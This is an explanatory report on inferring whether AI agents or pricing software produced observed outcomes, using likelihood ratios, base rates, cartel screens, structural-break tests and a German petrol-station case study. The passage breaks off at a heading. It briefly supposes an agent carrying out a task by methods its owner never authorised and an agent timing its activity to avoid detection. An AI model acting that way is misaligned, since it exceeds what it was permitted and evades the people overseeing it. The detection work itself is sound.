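# Inferring Hidden AI Agent Involvement from Aggregate Outcome Data

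## What outcome data can show about who or what acted

AI agents now set prices, post on social networks and help break into computer systems. An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human direction at each step. The people an agent affects, and many of the investigators who look into it, often see only its results. Inferring hidden agent involvement means using those results to work out whether software or people produced them.

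Suppose two shops in the same town sell the same kettle. Both charge £20 in January and £26 by June, and nearly every time one raises its price, the other follows within the day. An investigator has the complete price history of both shops and nothing else. Those histories could be exactly the same whether the wholesale price of kettles rose, the owners made an agreement over the phone, one owner saw the other's prices while walking past the window each morning, or both shops bought a program that sets prices for them.

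In its business guide *Price fixing*, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, considers the case of local petrol stations that raise their prices by the same amount at the same time. The agency says this could be price fixing, but it could also happen because crude oil has become more expensive and every station has passed on the cost. Stations also post their prices in public, so each can match the others quickly, and matching a rival is lawful. Evidence that the operators had talked and agreed on a plan would point to price fixing. Software makes the cause of high prices harder to identify, because two programs may keep prices high without anybody having talked.

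Price histories are outcome data, which are records of results, such as prices, posts, moves or incident counts, without access to the system or people that produced them. The FTC would like to see process evidence, meaning records of how a result came about, such as logs, code, contracts, messages or provider account data. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) explains that a price history traces only one path through a pricing program's policy, so it leaves out what the program would have done in situations that never came up.

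These questions now matter in practice. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), an October study of markets in which language models set prices, describes the evidence that pricing software raises real prices as substantial. In *Behind the Prompt*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026) counted 46,872 agents in the first twelve days of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. The cyberattacks of 2026, discussed in a later section, raise the same problem, and hardly anyone keeps the relevant records. A security practitioner told Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, that the teams who stop attacks do not record whether AI took part because knowing would not help them stop the breach.

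### Involvement, autonomy and harm

"Did AI do this?" combines three questions: whether any software was involved, whether it acted autonomously or carried out a person's decision, and whether it caused the harm, here the extra £6 on a kettle. Answering yes to one does not answer the next.

Even if both kettle shops use pricing software, meaning any program that sets or recommends prices, the owners may still have made every decision that matters. A program may consist of one rule that the owner typed in, such as matching the shop across the road but never going below £20. The case is less clear when the program learns. Q-learning programs try out prices and keep a running score of what each one earned, and in simulations they often arrive at high prices that nobody told them to charge. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) argues that the designers are still responsible.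 In its model, high prices appear when the designers coordinate their programs' settings. When each designer instead picks the best settings for itself, given what the other has picked, prices are noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. If this carries over to real markets, a steady high price between two learning programs may be a sign that two people colluded.

Autonomy also comes in degrees. An owner can tell an agent to "be helpful" or dictate the exact text of a post and when it should appear, and Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that real instructions fall anywhere between the two. One expert who spoke to Bollinger and colleagues expected many incidents to be mixed, with a person setting a broad task and the agent carrying it out by methods the person never authorised.

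Involvement does not establish harm either. In the study of German petrol stations that a later section examines, margins rose where both stations of a local pair had adopted pricing software, but not where only one had. That pattern does not hold everywhere. *Who Leads and Who Collects* also cites work by Brown and MacKay in which uneven adoption of faster pricing technology raised prices for all sellers.

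In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, Dawid and Musio (2021) distinguish asking whether a possible cause was present from asking whether it produced the outcome. Their opening example is a lawsuit in which more than 3,000 women claimed that Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, had given them diabetes. Asking whether a woman with diabetes had taken Lipitor is *backcasting*, which probability theory can handle because the unknown is a past event. Asking whether Lipitor caused her diabetes is *attribution*. In that case we already know that she took the drug and developed diabetes, and only the relation between the two is uncertain. The court also separated whether the drug can cause diabetes from whether it had done so in the women whose cases it examined closely, and it found for the manufacturer.

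Even an ideal experiment would not fully settle an attribution question. Suppose researchers assigned pricing software to markets at random, and prices jumped in 30 of every 100 markets with the software and 12 of every 100 without it (the numbers are invented). Then about 12 of every 100 markets with the software would have had a jump anyway. If those 12 are all among the 30 that had one, the software caused the other 18 jumps, or 60%. If the software instead prevented a jump in those 12, it caused all 30 jumps that occurred. The experiment cannot separate these cases because nobody can observe the same market at the same time with and without the software. So for a market that had both the software and a jump, the probability of causation lies somewhere between 60% and 100%. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) makes the general point that an interval of this kind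 remains even with the best and most extensive data.

### When a marker counts as evidence

Investigators usually start from a marker, a measurable feature of behaviour that they take as a sign of software. For example, the kettle shops might often change their prices at three in the morning. How strongly this suggests that they use agents depends on how many shops without agents do the same.

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

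*likelihood ratio = probability of the marker if an agent acted ÷ probability of the marker if no agent acted*

If 60% of agent-run shops change prices at night and 6% of other shops do, the ratio of the two rates is 10, and a night-time change is decent evidence of an agent. If 60% of both kinds do, the ratio is 1 and the change doesn't help tell them apart. A marker that is rare among other shops is evidence of an agent only if it is more common among agent-run ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives an example from a child abuse case, in which the prosecution offers evidence that the child rocks back and forth and that only 3% of children who have not been abused do so. If only 3% of abused children rock too, the rocking is no evidence of abuse.

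A marker can also be informative in only one direction. When an agent replies to a news event faster than any person could have written and sent it an instruction, Zerhoudi and colleagues count the speed as some evidence of autonomy, but a slow reply proves nothing. Three specialists interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues were sceptical of timing evidence in general, partly because an agent can restrict its activity to office hours if it has reason to. They put more trust in over-thoroughness, where an attacker does far more than the task needs, and in great sophistication aimed at a trivial target. These are reasonable guesses, but they come from only three people, and nobody has yet measured how often human attackers show the same traits, so neither marker has a usable likelihood ratio.

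To check a test, researchers need ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which cases involved software or an agent. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) had ground truth because the researchers knew which of 14 browser agents had left each trace of activity on a web page. They trained classifiers to name the agent from the trace. On the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect and both misses and wrong attributions lower the score, the best classifier reached 0.90 for an agent called UITars-7B and 0.69 for one running on Claude Opus 4.6. But the classifier worked from process evidence and had only to choose among 14 known candidates, and the kettle investigator has neither advantage.

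Combining several markers is easy to get wrong because the markers are often related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins for a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles. A mathematician multiplied the supposed frequencies of a beard, a moustache, a ponytail, a yellow convertible and some other features, and calculated a 1 in 12 million chance that a random couple would have them all. The jury convicted the couple, but California's Supreme Court reversed the verdict, in part because multiplication works only for independent features, and men with beards often have moustaches. Similarly, a shop that changes its prices at night probably also changes them often, whether a person or an AI agent sets them. An investigator who multiplies the likelihood ratios for these two markers therefore counts much of the same evidence twice.

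### Why the base rate matters

The probability that an accusation is right depends on both the likelihood ratio and the base rate, which is the share of all examined cases in which the suspected cause is present. A high likelihood ratio alone is therefore not enough to make an accusation probably right.

Suppose agents run 20 out of 1,000 markets, and a test flags 90% of those 20 and 5% of the other 980. The test flags 18 markets that agents run and 49 false positives, which are markets flagged even though no agent runs them. Agents therefore run 18 of the 67 flagged markets, or about 27%.

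Now suppose agents run 200 of the 1,000 markets. The same test flags 180 of those and 40 of the other 800, so agents run about 82% of the flagged markets. This share is higher than before only because agents run more of the markets; the test's error rates are the same.

Bayes' theorem, in the form that uses odds, gives the same answers in one line:

*odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence*

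The test flags 90% of agent-run markets and 5% of others, so its likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 5%, or 18. If 20 markets are agent-run and 980 are not, the odds that a given market is agent-run are 1 to 49, and a flag raises them to 18 to 49. If 200 are agent-run and 800 are not, a flag raises the odds from 1 to 4 to 18 to 4. It is therefore a mistake, known as the prosecutor's fallacy, to conclude from the 5% false-positive rate that a flagged market has a 95% chance of being agent-run.

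Nobody knows how many markets agents run, so one approach is to try a range of base rates and see whether the conclusion still holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does this for a paternity case in which 1 unrelated man in 1,121 would match the child's genes by chance. The match makes the man more than 90% likely to be the father if the probability before the test was above roughly 0.8%, which it nearly always is in a paternity suit. The market test is much weaker. A flagged market is 90% likely to be run by an agent only if agents run at least a third of all markets.

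The test would still be useful as a screen, a statistical test that picks out cases for investigation without trying to prove wrongdoing. An authority that investigated the 67 flagged markets instead of all 1,000 would still find 18 of the 20 run by agents. Treating all 67 as culprits would be a mistake, because the other 49 were not run by agents.

### Estimating a share and naming a culprit

A test can correctly estimate the share of markets run by agents even if most of the markets it flags are run by people. If *s* is the true share of agent-run markets, the test will flag about 0.90*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*) of all markets. It flagged 67 in 1,000. Setting the expression equal to 0.067 gives *s* = 0.02, the correct share, although nobody can tell which of the 67 are agent-run. When agents are rare, a small error in the false-positive rate, the share of human-run markets that the test flags,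 changes the estimate a lot. If the true rate were 6% instead of 5%, the same 67 flags would point to a share of about 0.8%.

*Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) describes a way to estimate how a change to a platform affects its human users when the platform cannot tell which accounts are human but can assign each a probability of being human. Averaging these probabilities over a large group gives the group's human share, and comparing groups with different shares separates the effect on humans from the effect on agents. In a simplified case, suppose one group is 80% human and another is 40% human, and a new message raises the average number of posts per account by 1.0 in the first and 0.6 in the second. The only pair of effects that fits both results is 1.2 extra posts per human and 0.2 per agent. The full method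 also allows for accounts that influence one another. It recovered the correct effects on a simulated platform, where the researchers knew them, but it depends on the starting probabilities being sound.

Philosophers of law have argued for decades about whether the share of a group that did something can justify a conclusion about one member. In a well-known example, 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 of them paid. Any given spectator is slightly more likely than not to have sneaked in, which would nominally meet the civil standard of proof, yet it would be odd for the organisers to win a suit against one of them on that figure alone. It is less clear why. Some scholars answer that all evidence, including eyewitness testimony, works by placing a person in a class with others, and a few would accept the verdict. Still, a platform that knows that 60% of its accounts are agents can use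 that figure to set its rules, but has very little reason to ban any particular account.

### When more data would not help

Our kettle investigator has six months of prices and might ask for six years. More prices would help if the sample is too small, but not if this kind of data could never settle the question. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces this distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 proposed imagining that we know the full probability distribution of everything observable, which endless observation would approach but never quite reach. A fact is identifiable if this knowledge would settle it, which means that enough data of the available kind could settle it in principle. If the fact would still be open, it is not identifiable, and only a different kind of data would help.

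Manski's basic example is missing answers. Suppose an authority asks 100 shops whether they use pricing software. Thirty say yes, 30 say no and 40 do not reply. The true share could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Asking 10,000 shops would not narrow this range if they replied in the same proportions. The authority could report 50% by assuming that the shops that did not reply resemble the others, but the precision would come from the assumption, and shops with something to hide may well be the ones that did not reply. Manski advises reporting the range.

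Price histories can fail in the same way. In the simplest model of Eschenbaum and Meylahn, two firms choose among three prices and remember only the last round, so there are nine possible situations. Once both firms have settled on a price, the history shows the same situation over and over. Whether a price cut would start a punishing price war depends on what the firms' pricing programs would do in the other eight. The model has 28 stable pairs of strategies that look competitive by their main outcome. In 27 of these, the firms would also keep up a higher price indefinitely if play started there, because the threat of permanently low prices would deter each from undercutting the other. A history of low prices would not reveal this, however long it was, but an auditor who could test the programs in all nine situations would see it.

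Zerhoudi and colleagues think that autonomy on a platform like Moltbook is unidentifiable in this sense, at least for single posts. Any post an agent makes by itself could also have resulted, with the same words and timing, from its owner's private instruction, and no classifier can rule that out while the instructions stay hidden. They present this as a conjecture. The argument for it seems good as far as certainty goes, but it doesn't show that the two explanations are always equally probable. They are not equally probable in the paper's own example of a very fast reply, and a likelihood ratio well above 1 is useful even without certainty. Zerhoudi and colleagues also accept that a platform could partly resolve the matter by disclosing the agents' instructions, which are process evidence.

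## Cartel screens: finding collusion from breaks in prices

Long before pricing software was a concern, economists used price records to look for cartels, which are groups of competing firms that secretly agree on prices or divide up customers. Researchers looking for pricing software now use many of the same methods, which have the same weaknesses.

Harrington's *Detecting Cartels* (2004) distinguishes structural from behavioural screens. A structural screen picks out industries in which collusion would be easy because they have few firms, near-identical products and steady demand. It would flag our two kettle shops without using any price data. A behavioural screen picks out firms that act as if they were colluding, for example by all raising their prices when costs haven't changed.

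Harrington has little faith in structural screens because he expects few markets to have a cartel, even among those that look ideal for one, so most flags would be false positives. As an exception, he mentions hearing that the Dutch competition authority uncovered collusion in the shrimp industry with such a screen. He had also heard that cartels may be unusually common in the Netherlands, which would make a flag there more reliable.

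He also advises against treating high profit margins as a sign of collusion, since patents, distinctive products and customers who don't shop around can all keep margins high. A sudden jump in margins is more suspicious, because a change in costs or demand large enough to cause one should be easy to observe.

### Steady prices as a warning sign

The best-known behavioural screen flags prices that vary too little. Competing firms adjust their prices as their costs change. A cartel's prices may stay the same for longer, because its members have to agree on every change and frequent changes make cheating harder to notice. The usual measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the price divided by its average. For a kettle with an average price of £25, a standard deviation of £2 gives a coefficient of 8%, and a standard deviation of 50p gives 2%.

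The OECD's *Ex Officio Cartel Investigations and the Use of Screens to Detect Cartels* (2013) describes how Abrantes-Metz and colleagues tested a price screen on frozen perch sold to US military bases. The suppliers had rigged their bids, and prices varied much less during the conspiracy than before or after it. The researchers then screened petrol stations in Louisville, Kentucky, and found nothing suspicious.

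Researchers who later studied the cartels in lysine and citric acid, two industrial chemicals, found strong evidence that prices had risen but only mixed evidence that they had become steadier. A cartel may not be able to keep its price steady if it leaves out some producers or faces a large cost shock.

Economic theory also gives reasons to expect the opposite pattern. If cartel members cannot see how much the others sell, they may need occasional price wars to deter cheating. Robert Porter found such price wars in a nineteenth-century American railway cartel, whose prices fell by about 40% when one began. Lists of collusive markers therefore include both unusually steady prices and abrupt switches between high and low ones. An investigator who goes through such a list after seeing the data can probably find a marker that fits, so it is important to choose one beforehand.

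### Searching for the date of a break

A break test requires fewer assumptions about how a cartel behaves. It looks for a structural break, a lasting change in the process that generates a series, on the theory that firms set prices differently once they collude. The simplest version is a regression that predicts the price from costs and a before/after variable:

*price = a + b × cost + d × D + error*

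*D* is 0 before some candidate date and 1 from then on, so *d* measures how far the price moved at that date after allowing for costs. The investigator fits the regression once without *D* and once with it. Each time, the differences between the actual and predicted prices are squared and added up, giving *S₀* without *D* and *S₁* with it. The F-statistic compares the two:

*F = (S₀ − S₁) ÷ (S₁ ÷ (n − k))*

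Here *n* is the number of months and *k* is the number of coefficients in the regression that includes *D*. F is large if splitting the series at that date removes a lot of the error.

Suppose a kettle shop's margin over the wholesale price in ten successive months is £5, £6, £5, £6, £5, £8, £9, £8, £9 and £8. (Using the margin keeps the arithmetic short, but assumes that the shop passes on costs pound for pound.) The squared errors around the overall average of £6.90 add up to 24.9. Splitting the series after the fifth month gives averages of £5.40 and £8.40, and the squared errors around those add up to 2.4. F is 22.5 divided by 0.3, or 75. Splitting one month earlier gives an F of about 9, and one month later about 17.

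An investigator who already has a date in mind, such as the day both owners joined a trade association, can check for a break in prices at that date with the Chow test, which needs only one F-statistic. Harrington warns that the test is invalid if the date comes from looking at the same prices, because the investigator has then chosen the date for the jump the test is meant to detect.

If there is no such date, the investigator can compute F for every possible date and take the largest value. Richard Quandt proposed this in 1960, and the largest F is called the Quandt likelihood ratio, or QLR. Researchers usually leave out dates near either end of the series, often the first and last 15%, because too few months would remain on one side of the break.

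The QLR needs a higher threshold than an ordinary F-test because it is the largest of many F-statistics, so it is more likely to be large by chance. In a long series where nothing has changed, the F for a single date fixed in advance exceeds about 3.84 only 5% of the time. *Cartel Dating* (Boswijk, Bun and Schinkel, 2016) gives a corresponding threshold of 8.58 for the largest F over the middle 70% of dates. An F of 6 is therefore good evidence of a break if the investigator chose the date beforehand, but not if a search found it. The gap remains when more coefficients can change. In an example with seven, *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) gives a 1% threshold of 26.72; the threshold for a known date would be about 18.5.

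The basic QLR also assumes only one break, whereas a cartel that forms and later collapses produces two. Boswijk and colleagues studied European prices of sodium chlorate, a chemical used to bleach paper pulp, from 1993 to 2005. A cartel had raised these prices for several years, yet the one-break statistic was only 1.36. A single break, wherever it is placed, leaves normal and cartel prices together on one side. A test for two breaks gave a statistic of 27.34, above the threshold of 7.92, with breaks estimated at January 1995 and February 2002, the latter two years after the cartel's official end.

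### Three pasta markets

*A structural break cartel screen for dating and detecting collusion* (Crede, 2015) applies break tests to the pasta markets of Italy, Spain and France, using monthly data from 2003 to 2012. Italian producers ran a cartel from October 2006 to March 2008, and Spanish producers ran one for about three months in 2007. France had no cartel. Durum wheat, the main ingredient, became much more expensive in 2006 and 2007, so pasta prices rose in all three countries, which makes it harder to tell collusion from rising costs. Prices rose by as much as 82% in Italy and 49% in Spain, and by around 30% in France.

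Crede first built a model of normal pricing for each country. It predicted the monthly change in the pasta price from changes in household spending and in the costs of wheat, labour, energy and borrowing. Some of these changes take months to affect the pasta price, and Crede chose the delays using only data from before 2007, when pricing looked competitive.

Crede then used three tests other than the QLR to check whether the model kept working. CUSUM adds up the model's errors from the start of the series. If the model still holds, positive and negative errors roughly cancel out, but if firms start to charge more than costs can explain, the sum drifts away from zero. MOSUM does the same within a window that moves through the series. The moving-estimates test recalculates the model's coefficients inside such a window and looks for shifts. Crede ran the two moving-window tests with four window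 widths each, which together with CUSUM gave nine results per country.

At the 5% level, seven of the nine tests detected a break in Italy, seven in Spain, and two in France. An eighth test in Spain was borderline. Crede followed the majority of tests in each country, and so flagged Italy and Spain, which had cartels, and cleared France, which did not.

This is encouraging, but the trial was small. Crede knew in advance which markets had cartels, and one clean market isn't enough to estimate a false-positive rate. Two of the nine French tests raised alarms, but they can't be used to estimate that rate either, because all nine tests used the same prices.

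The screen's dates are less impressive than its flags. Crede dates the first Italian break to June 2007 using data that run to 2012. Somebody running the test in June 2007 would not yet have had the months of high prices that reveal the break, so the date doesn't support Crede's conclusion that the screen detected the cartel nine months before the Italian authority did. In Spain, the estimated start moved between March and July 2007 depending on a setting. The method also found Spanish breaks in 2008 and 2011, long after the cartel had ended. Crede suggests these mark the beginning and end of tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices above the competitive level by adjusting to one another without an agreement. That may be right, but there is no ground truth to check it against.

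### How honest firms get flagged

The French case also shows how easily a cost shock can be mistaken for a cartel. When Crede tested the French pasta price without costs, the moving-window tests found a break that was absent from the full model. An investigator with prices but no cost data, like ours in the kettle example, would have accused the French producers.

Mergers can also cause false alarms. Harrington points out that average prices should rise after a merger, or after a competitor leaves the market, whether or not the remaining firms form a cartel. Cartels are also most likely to form at these times, so the timing of the break doesn't help much to tell the two apart. New regulation can cause a false alarm too. If a safety rule forces every shop to sell kettles with a more expensive switch from 1 March, prices will jump together that day, and a regression that omits the cost of the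 switch will show a break.

Testing many markets produces false positives even if every test works as intended. If an authority screens 20 independent markets at the 5% level and none has a cartel, the chance of at least one false flag is 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. The authority would then test each of the 20 markets at the 0.25% level, which keeps the overall chance of a false flag below 5% but makes real cartels easier to miss.

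In a study that Harrington reviews, Bajari and Ye examined bids for road-maintenance contracts in Minnesota and the Dakotas. They tested whether the bids of 23 pairs of firms moved together more than costs could explain. Four pairs failed at the 5% level, when about one would by chance. Bajari and Ye set aside three of the four because those firms rarely bid against each other. Another test pointed to a different pair, which left two suspect pairs, and both included a firm with an earlier conviction for bid rigging. Although these results suggested collusion, when Bajari and Ye compared full models of competition and collusion, they found that competition had a probability close to one. That finding depended heavily on what industry experts believed about extreme profit margins, so I would not treat the case as settled either way.

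Serial correlation, where whatever the regression fails to explain in one month tends to carry over into the next, is a less visible problem but can be a very large one. If a kettle costs £1 more than predicted in March because a rival has run out of stock, it will probably still cost more than predicted in April. Twelve months of prices then contain less information than twelve independent observations, but the ordinary F-statistic treats them as independent.

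Suppose the correlation between the errors of neighbouring months is 0.7, between errors two months apart 0.7² = 0.49, and so on. In a long series, the variance of an average is then larger than it would be with independent months by a factor of

*1 + 2 × (0.7 + 0.49 + 0.343 + …) = (1 + 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.7) ≈ 5.7*

The 2 appears because each month is correlated with both earlier and later months. Five years of monthly prices are equivalent to only about 11 independent observations.

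A break test compares the average before a date with the average after it, and F divides the squared difference by the variance that difference would have if months were independent. Here that variance is too small by a factor of 5.7, which inflates F by about the same factor. An F of 10, enough to pass the QLR threshold, falls to about 1.8 when corrected. Even for a single date fixed in advance, an uncorrected 5% test would flag about 41% of series in which nothing had changed.

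Including the previous months' prices in the regression removes much, but not always all, of the problem. Boswijk and colleagues did this and still recommend a bootstrap, which generates many artificial price series that are as persistent as the real one but have no break, then sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of their test statistics exceed. For sodium chlorate, this raised the one-break threshold from 8.58 to 14.75. Their own finding of two breaks looks less certain by this standard. It holds if breaks may be as close together as 10% of the series, but if the minimum is 15%, the two-break statistic falls to 8.44, well below the bootstrapped threshold of 11.81. Two of the three authors had served as expert witnesses for a company seeking damages from the cartel.

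### Why authorities are wary

The OECD paper supports screening but describes its limits. Screens have rarely served as proof, although courts in Mexico once accepted screening results as sufficient. Detailed data can be hard to get, and asking firms for it may warn them. Monthly averages may give a completely different result from daily prices. An authority that doesn't know that two firms have the same owner may mistake their common pricing for a conspiracy. Economists learn what collusion looks like from the cartels that authorities have caught, so the markers may not work for cartels that hide well.

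Most screens also cannot distinguish an agreement from tacit collusion, which is generally legal, and this limit matters even more with pricing software. The OECD paper treats LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, as one exception, where the data did point towards an explicit agreement. For a year before August 2007, the banks whose daily estimates determined the rate submitted almost identical figures. The estimates were sealed, yet the banks sometimes all moved to the same new figure on the same day, which gradual learning from one another could hardly explain.

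Cartels can also adapt to screens. The US Department of Justice once ran a programme to detect identical bids, and bidders who knew about it began to submit nearly identical ones instead. In 2013 the department told the OECD that its screens had produced no solid leads and that it had no plans to resume screening. A cartel could similarly avoid a break test by raising prices slowly. Crede argues that many small increases would make a cartel less stable, but the OECD paper takes the risk more seriously. A patient cartel might well accept lower profits temporarily to avoid detection.

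### Tests that competitive firms should pass

Most of these false positives arise because the investigator has to model competition and may model it wrongly. A newer approach flags only behaviour that is inconsistent with every competitive model. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) develops this approach for auctions in which the lowest bidder wins a public contract. In Japanese data, the paper finds that winning bids tend to be isolated, with surprisingly few losing bids just above them.

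To see why this is suspicious, suppose a builder wins 30 contracts with bids of £100,000 each, and no rival ever bids between £100,000 and £101,000. The builder could have added £1,000 to every bid, won the same 30 contracts and earned another £30,000. This is true whatever the work cost and whatever the builder knew about its rivals, so a competitive firm should not keep passing up the money. A cartel has a reason to leave the gap, because the firms that have agreed to lose bid clearly higher to make sure the chosen winner gets the contract.

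This argument works without cost data only if the pattern is strong. Suppose the higher bids would have lost the builder one contract. It would have earned an extra £29,000 on the other 29 but lost the profit on that one, so its original bids would make sense if that profit was more than £29,000. Chassang and colleagues therefore claim only that extreme forms of the pattern are incompatible with competition. They use the bids to calculate the smallest share of auctions that must have been noncompetitive to produce the data. *Data Driven Regulation*, an earlier working paper by Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, calls tests of this kind "safe", meaning that competitive bidders pass them with probability one.

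Chassang and Kawai (2025) describe two related tests in *Collusion in Public Procurement*. One uses Japanese auctions from 2003 to 2005 in which the government set a secret maximum price and asked for new bids if every bid was above it. When the two lowest bids were almost tied in the first round, a competing runner-up should have had a nearly even chance of underbidding the leader in the second. Instead, the same firm stayed lowest more than 95% of the time. The second- and third-placed firms, however, swapped places about half the time when their bids were close, as expected if neither was trying to win.

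The other test compares firms that barely won with firms that barely lost. Under competition, the winner of a close contest is nearly random, so the two groups should look alike. Around Cincinnati in the 1980s, dairies had agreed that whichever firm already supplied a school district would keep the contract. Narrow winners there were the existing supplier roughly three-quarters of the time or more, and narrow losers only about a fifth of the time. Elsewhere in Ohio, narrow winners and narrow losers were the existing supplier about equally often. This evidence is stronger than that from most screens because two of the three accused dairies had confessed and the rest of the state provides a comparison.

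Kawai, Nakabayashi and Shimamoto, in *A Study of Bid-Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, used the same approach in five places. In Indonesia, firms that narrowly won had less unfinished work than firms that narrowly lost, which suggests that firms were taking turns winning. Kawai and coauthors estimate that at least about 3% of all Indonesian auctions were noncompetitive. The true share could be much higher, because the test misses any cartel whose bids could also have come from competing firms.

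Firms can learn to produce such bids. Kawai and Nakabayashi followed a group of firms after an intervention and found that their bids now passed the test for bid rigging. The evidence suggested that the firms were still colluding and had started to hide it. Harrington had anticipated a simple way to evade the tests that Bajari and Ye used. Cartel members can work out what they would have bid as competitors and all raise those bids by the same percentage.

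The tests also assume that competitive firms don't pass up easy profits. A builder who bids by a crude rule of thumb, or whose software follows a fixed formula, might pass them up without colluding with anyone. Chassang and Kawai note that suspicious bids alone often do not give grounds for legal action. They suggest that buyers who suspect a cartel change the auction instead, for example by hiding the losing bids so that members find it harder to check on one another. The kettle investigator cannot use these tests, since shop prices come without a record of losing bids.

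## German petrol stations: inferring pricing software from changes in behaviour

The break tests that economists use to look for cartels can also be used to look for new pricing software. In the first large attempt, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) had minute-by-minute prices for about 16,000 German petrol stations but no information on which of them used pricing software. They inferred it from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. In places with two stations, they found that profit margins rose by about 28% once both had adopted software and didn't change if only one had. This result depends on having identified the adopters correctly.

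### From prices to a list of suspected users

Since August 2013, German stations have had to report every price change to a government unit so that drivers can look up the cheapest petrol nearby. The researchers used prices from January 2016 to December 2018 for E10, a common petrol blend. E10 cost €1.34 a litre on average, including the station's margin of 7.9 cents over the regional wholesale price after tax. They treated each postcode as a market. About 2,100 postcodes had one station (a monopoly) and about 1,300 had two (a duopoly).

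They had a rough idea of when the software arrived. In December 2017 the trade magazine *Tankstop* reported that a2i Systems, a Danish company, had begun to offer its pricing program to German stations. The program trains on past sales, competitors' prices and conditions such as the weather. It then sets prices meant to maximise profit and learns from the sales that follow. According to a2i's website, it can "rapidly, continuously, and intelligently react" to the market. The researchers turned this promise into three markers, each averaged by week:

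- the number of price changes a day;
- the average size of a change;
- the response time, meaning how many minutes pass between a price change by the nearest station of another brand, if there is one within a kilometre, and the station's own next change.

The researchers expected pricing software to make price changes more frequent, smaller and faster. They tested each of these three measures at each station for a structural break, using the QLR test that cartel researchers use. They controlled for the oil price and set the 5% critical value at 8.68. After the usual trimming at both ends of the sample, about 109 weeks remained in which a break could fall.

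Stations where the test found a break in the number of price changes went from 5.5 changes a day to 9.2. The average response time fell from 80 minutes to 52, and the average price change shrank from 4.1 cents to 3.4. The researchers labelled a station an adopter if at least two of its markers showed a break within eight weeks of each other, which gave them 4,441 adopters, about 30% of their final sample.

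### Why one marker is not enough

Of the 13,426 stations the researchers could test, 12,402 had a significant break in the number of price changes and 11,264 had one in the size of changes. The researchers could calculate a response time only for the 5,908 stations with a close enough rival, and 5,449 of these had a significant break in it. Each test therefore found a break at between 84% and 92% of stations, when it should find one at about 5% if nothing has changed. It is very unlikely that nine in ten German stations bought AI pricing software within three years, and the researchers don't suggest that they did.

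Serial correlation is probably part of the explanation, since pricing habits surely carry over from week to week. Stations also change their habits for ordinary reasons. In 2015 Shell promised to match competitors' prices. At about that time, Shell and Aral, the two largest brands, began to raise prices around midday, and smaller brands partly followed. Shell and Aral accounted for more than 40% of the stations with a 2016 break in the size of price changes. A change of company policy is enough to explain their breaks, without any new software.

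A single marker is therefore almost worthless as evidence of adoption. Suppose that 30% of stations adopted software and that all of them had a break in the number of price changes. About 89% of the other stations must also have had a break to produce the total of 12,402. The likelihood ratio is 100% divided by 89%, or about 1.1, so a break barely changes the odds that a station adopted software.

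### How many breaks coincide by chance?

Requiring two markers to break together is a sensible remedy, because a new manager might only change prices more often, whereas a program should change several aspects of pricing at once. But two unrelated breaks will sometimes fall close together. The following estimate of how often this happens is this report's own, based on the counts in the September 2020 version of the study.

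Suppose a station's two break dates are independent and equally likely to fall in any of the 109 eligible weeks. There are 109 × 109 = 11,881 possible pairs of dates. In 109 of them both breaks fall in the same week, in 2 × 108 they are one week apart, in 2 × 107 they are two weeks apart, and so on. The chance that they fall within eight weeks of each other is

*(109 + 2 × (108 + 107 + … + 101)) ÷ 11,881 = 1,781 ÷ 11,881 ≈ 15%*

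The actual share for the number and size of price changes was 23% (3,104 out of 13,426). Chance alone could account for about two-thirds of these matches.

The 15% chance figure is probably too low, because break dates bunch together. If half of the dates for each marker fell in the same 13 weeks, a quarter of stations would have both dates in that period by chance, nearly always within eight weeks of each other. The chance figure would then be about 29%. The actual bunching looks milder. Over half of the breaks in the number of changes came in the spring and summer of 2017, and over a quarter of the breaks in size came in that summer. Spreading the dates evenly within those seasons gives a chance figure of about 17%, and any bunching within a season would raise it further. But a wave of software adoption would also bunch the dates, so an investigator can't simply subtract the bunching as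 noise.

The two markers are also linked by arithmetic. A station that lowers its price by 12 cents over a day can do so in three steps of 4 cents or six steps of 2 cents. If it starts changing prices more often, the changes will tend to be smaller, whether a person or software sets them. The markers are therefore not independent, like the beards and moustaches in the Collins trial. Assad and colleagues corrected for a similar link between response time and the number of changes, but they describe no such correction for size.

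The remaining pairs of markers give less support. Response time and the number of changes broke within eight weeks of each other at 1,062 of the 5,908 stations, or 18%. Response time and the size of changes did so at 812, or 14%, no more than chance would produce. The number and size of changes, the pair that most exceeds chance, is therefore also the pair with the uncorrected link.

Under the same assumptions, about 26% of stations would pass the whole rule, which requires any two markers, by chance. Allowing for stations whose breaks were not significant lowers this to about 21%. The rule flagged 33% of the 13,426 stations. If real adopters always passed, between 50% and 70% of the flagged stations would be false positives. This estimate is rough and could be too high or too low, but the flagged stations are far from a list of known software users.

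A December 2020 version of the paper has a more encouraging result. Assad and colleagues shortened the window from eight weeks to four, which should have cut the share of stations passing by chance from 26% to about 15%, but the rule still flagged about 30%. If nothing else in the procedure changed, many of the matches were closer together than would be expected by chance.

### What happened to margins

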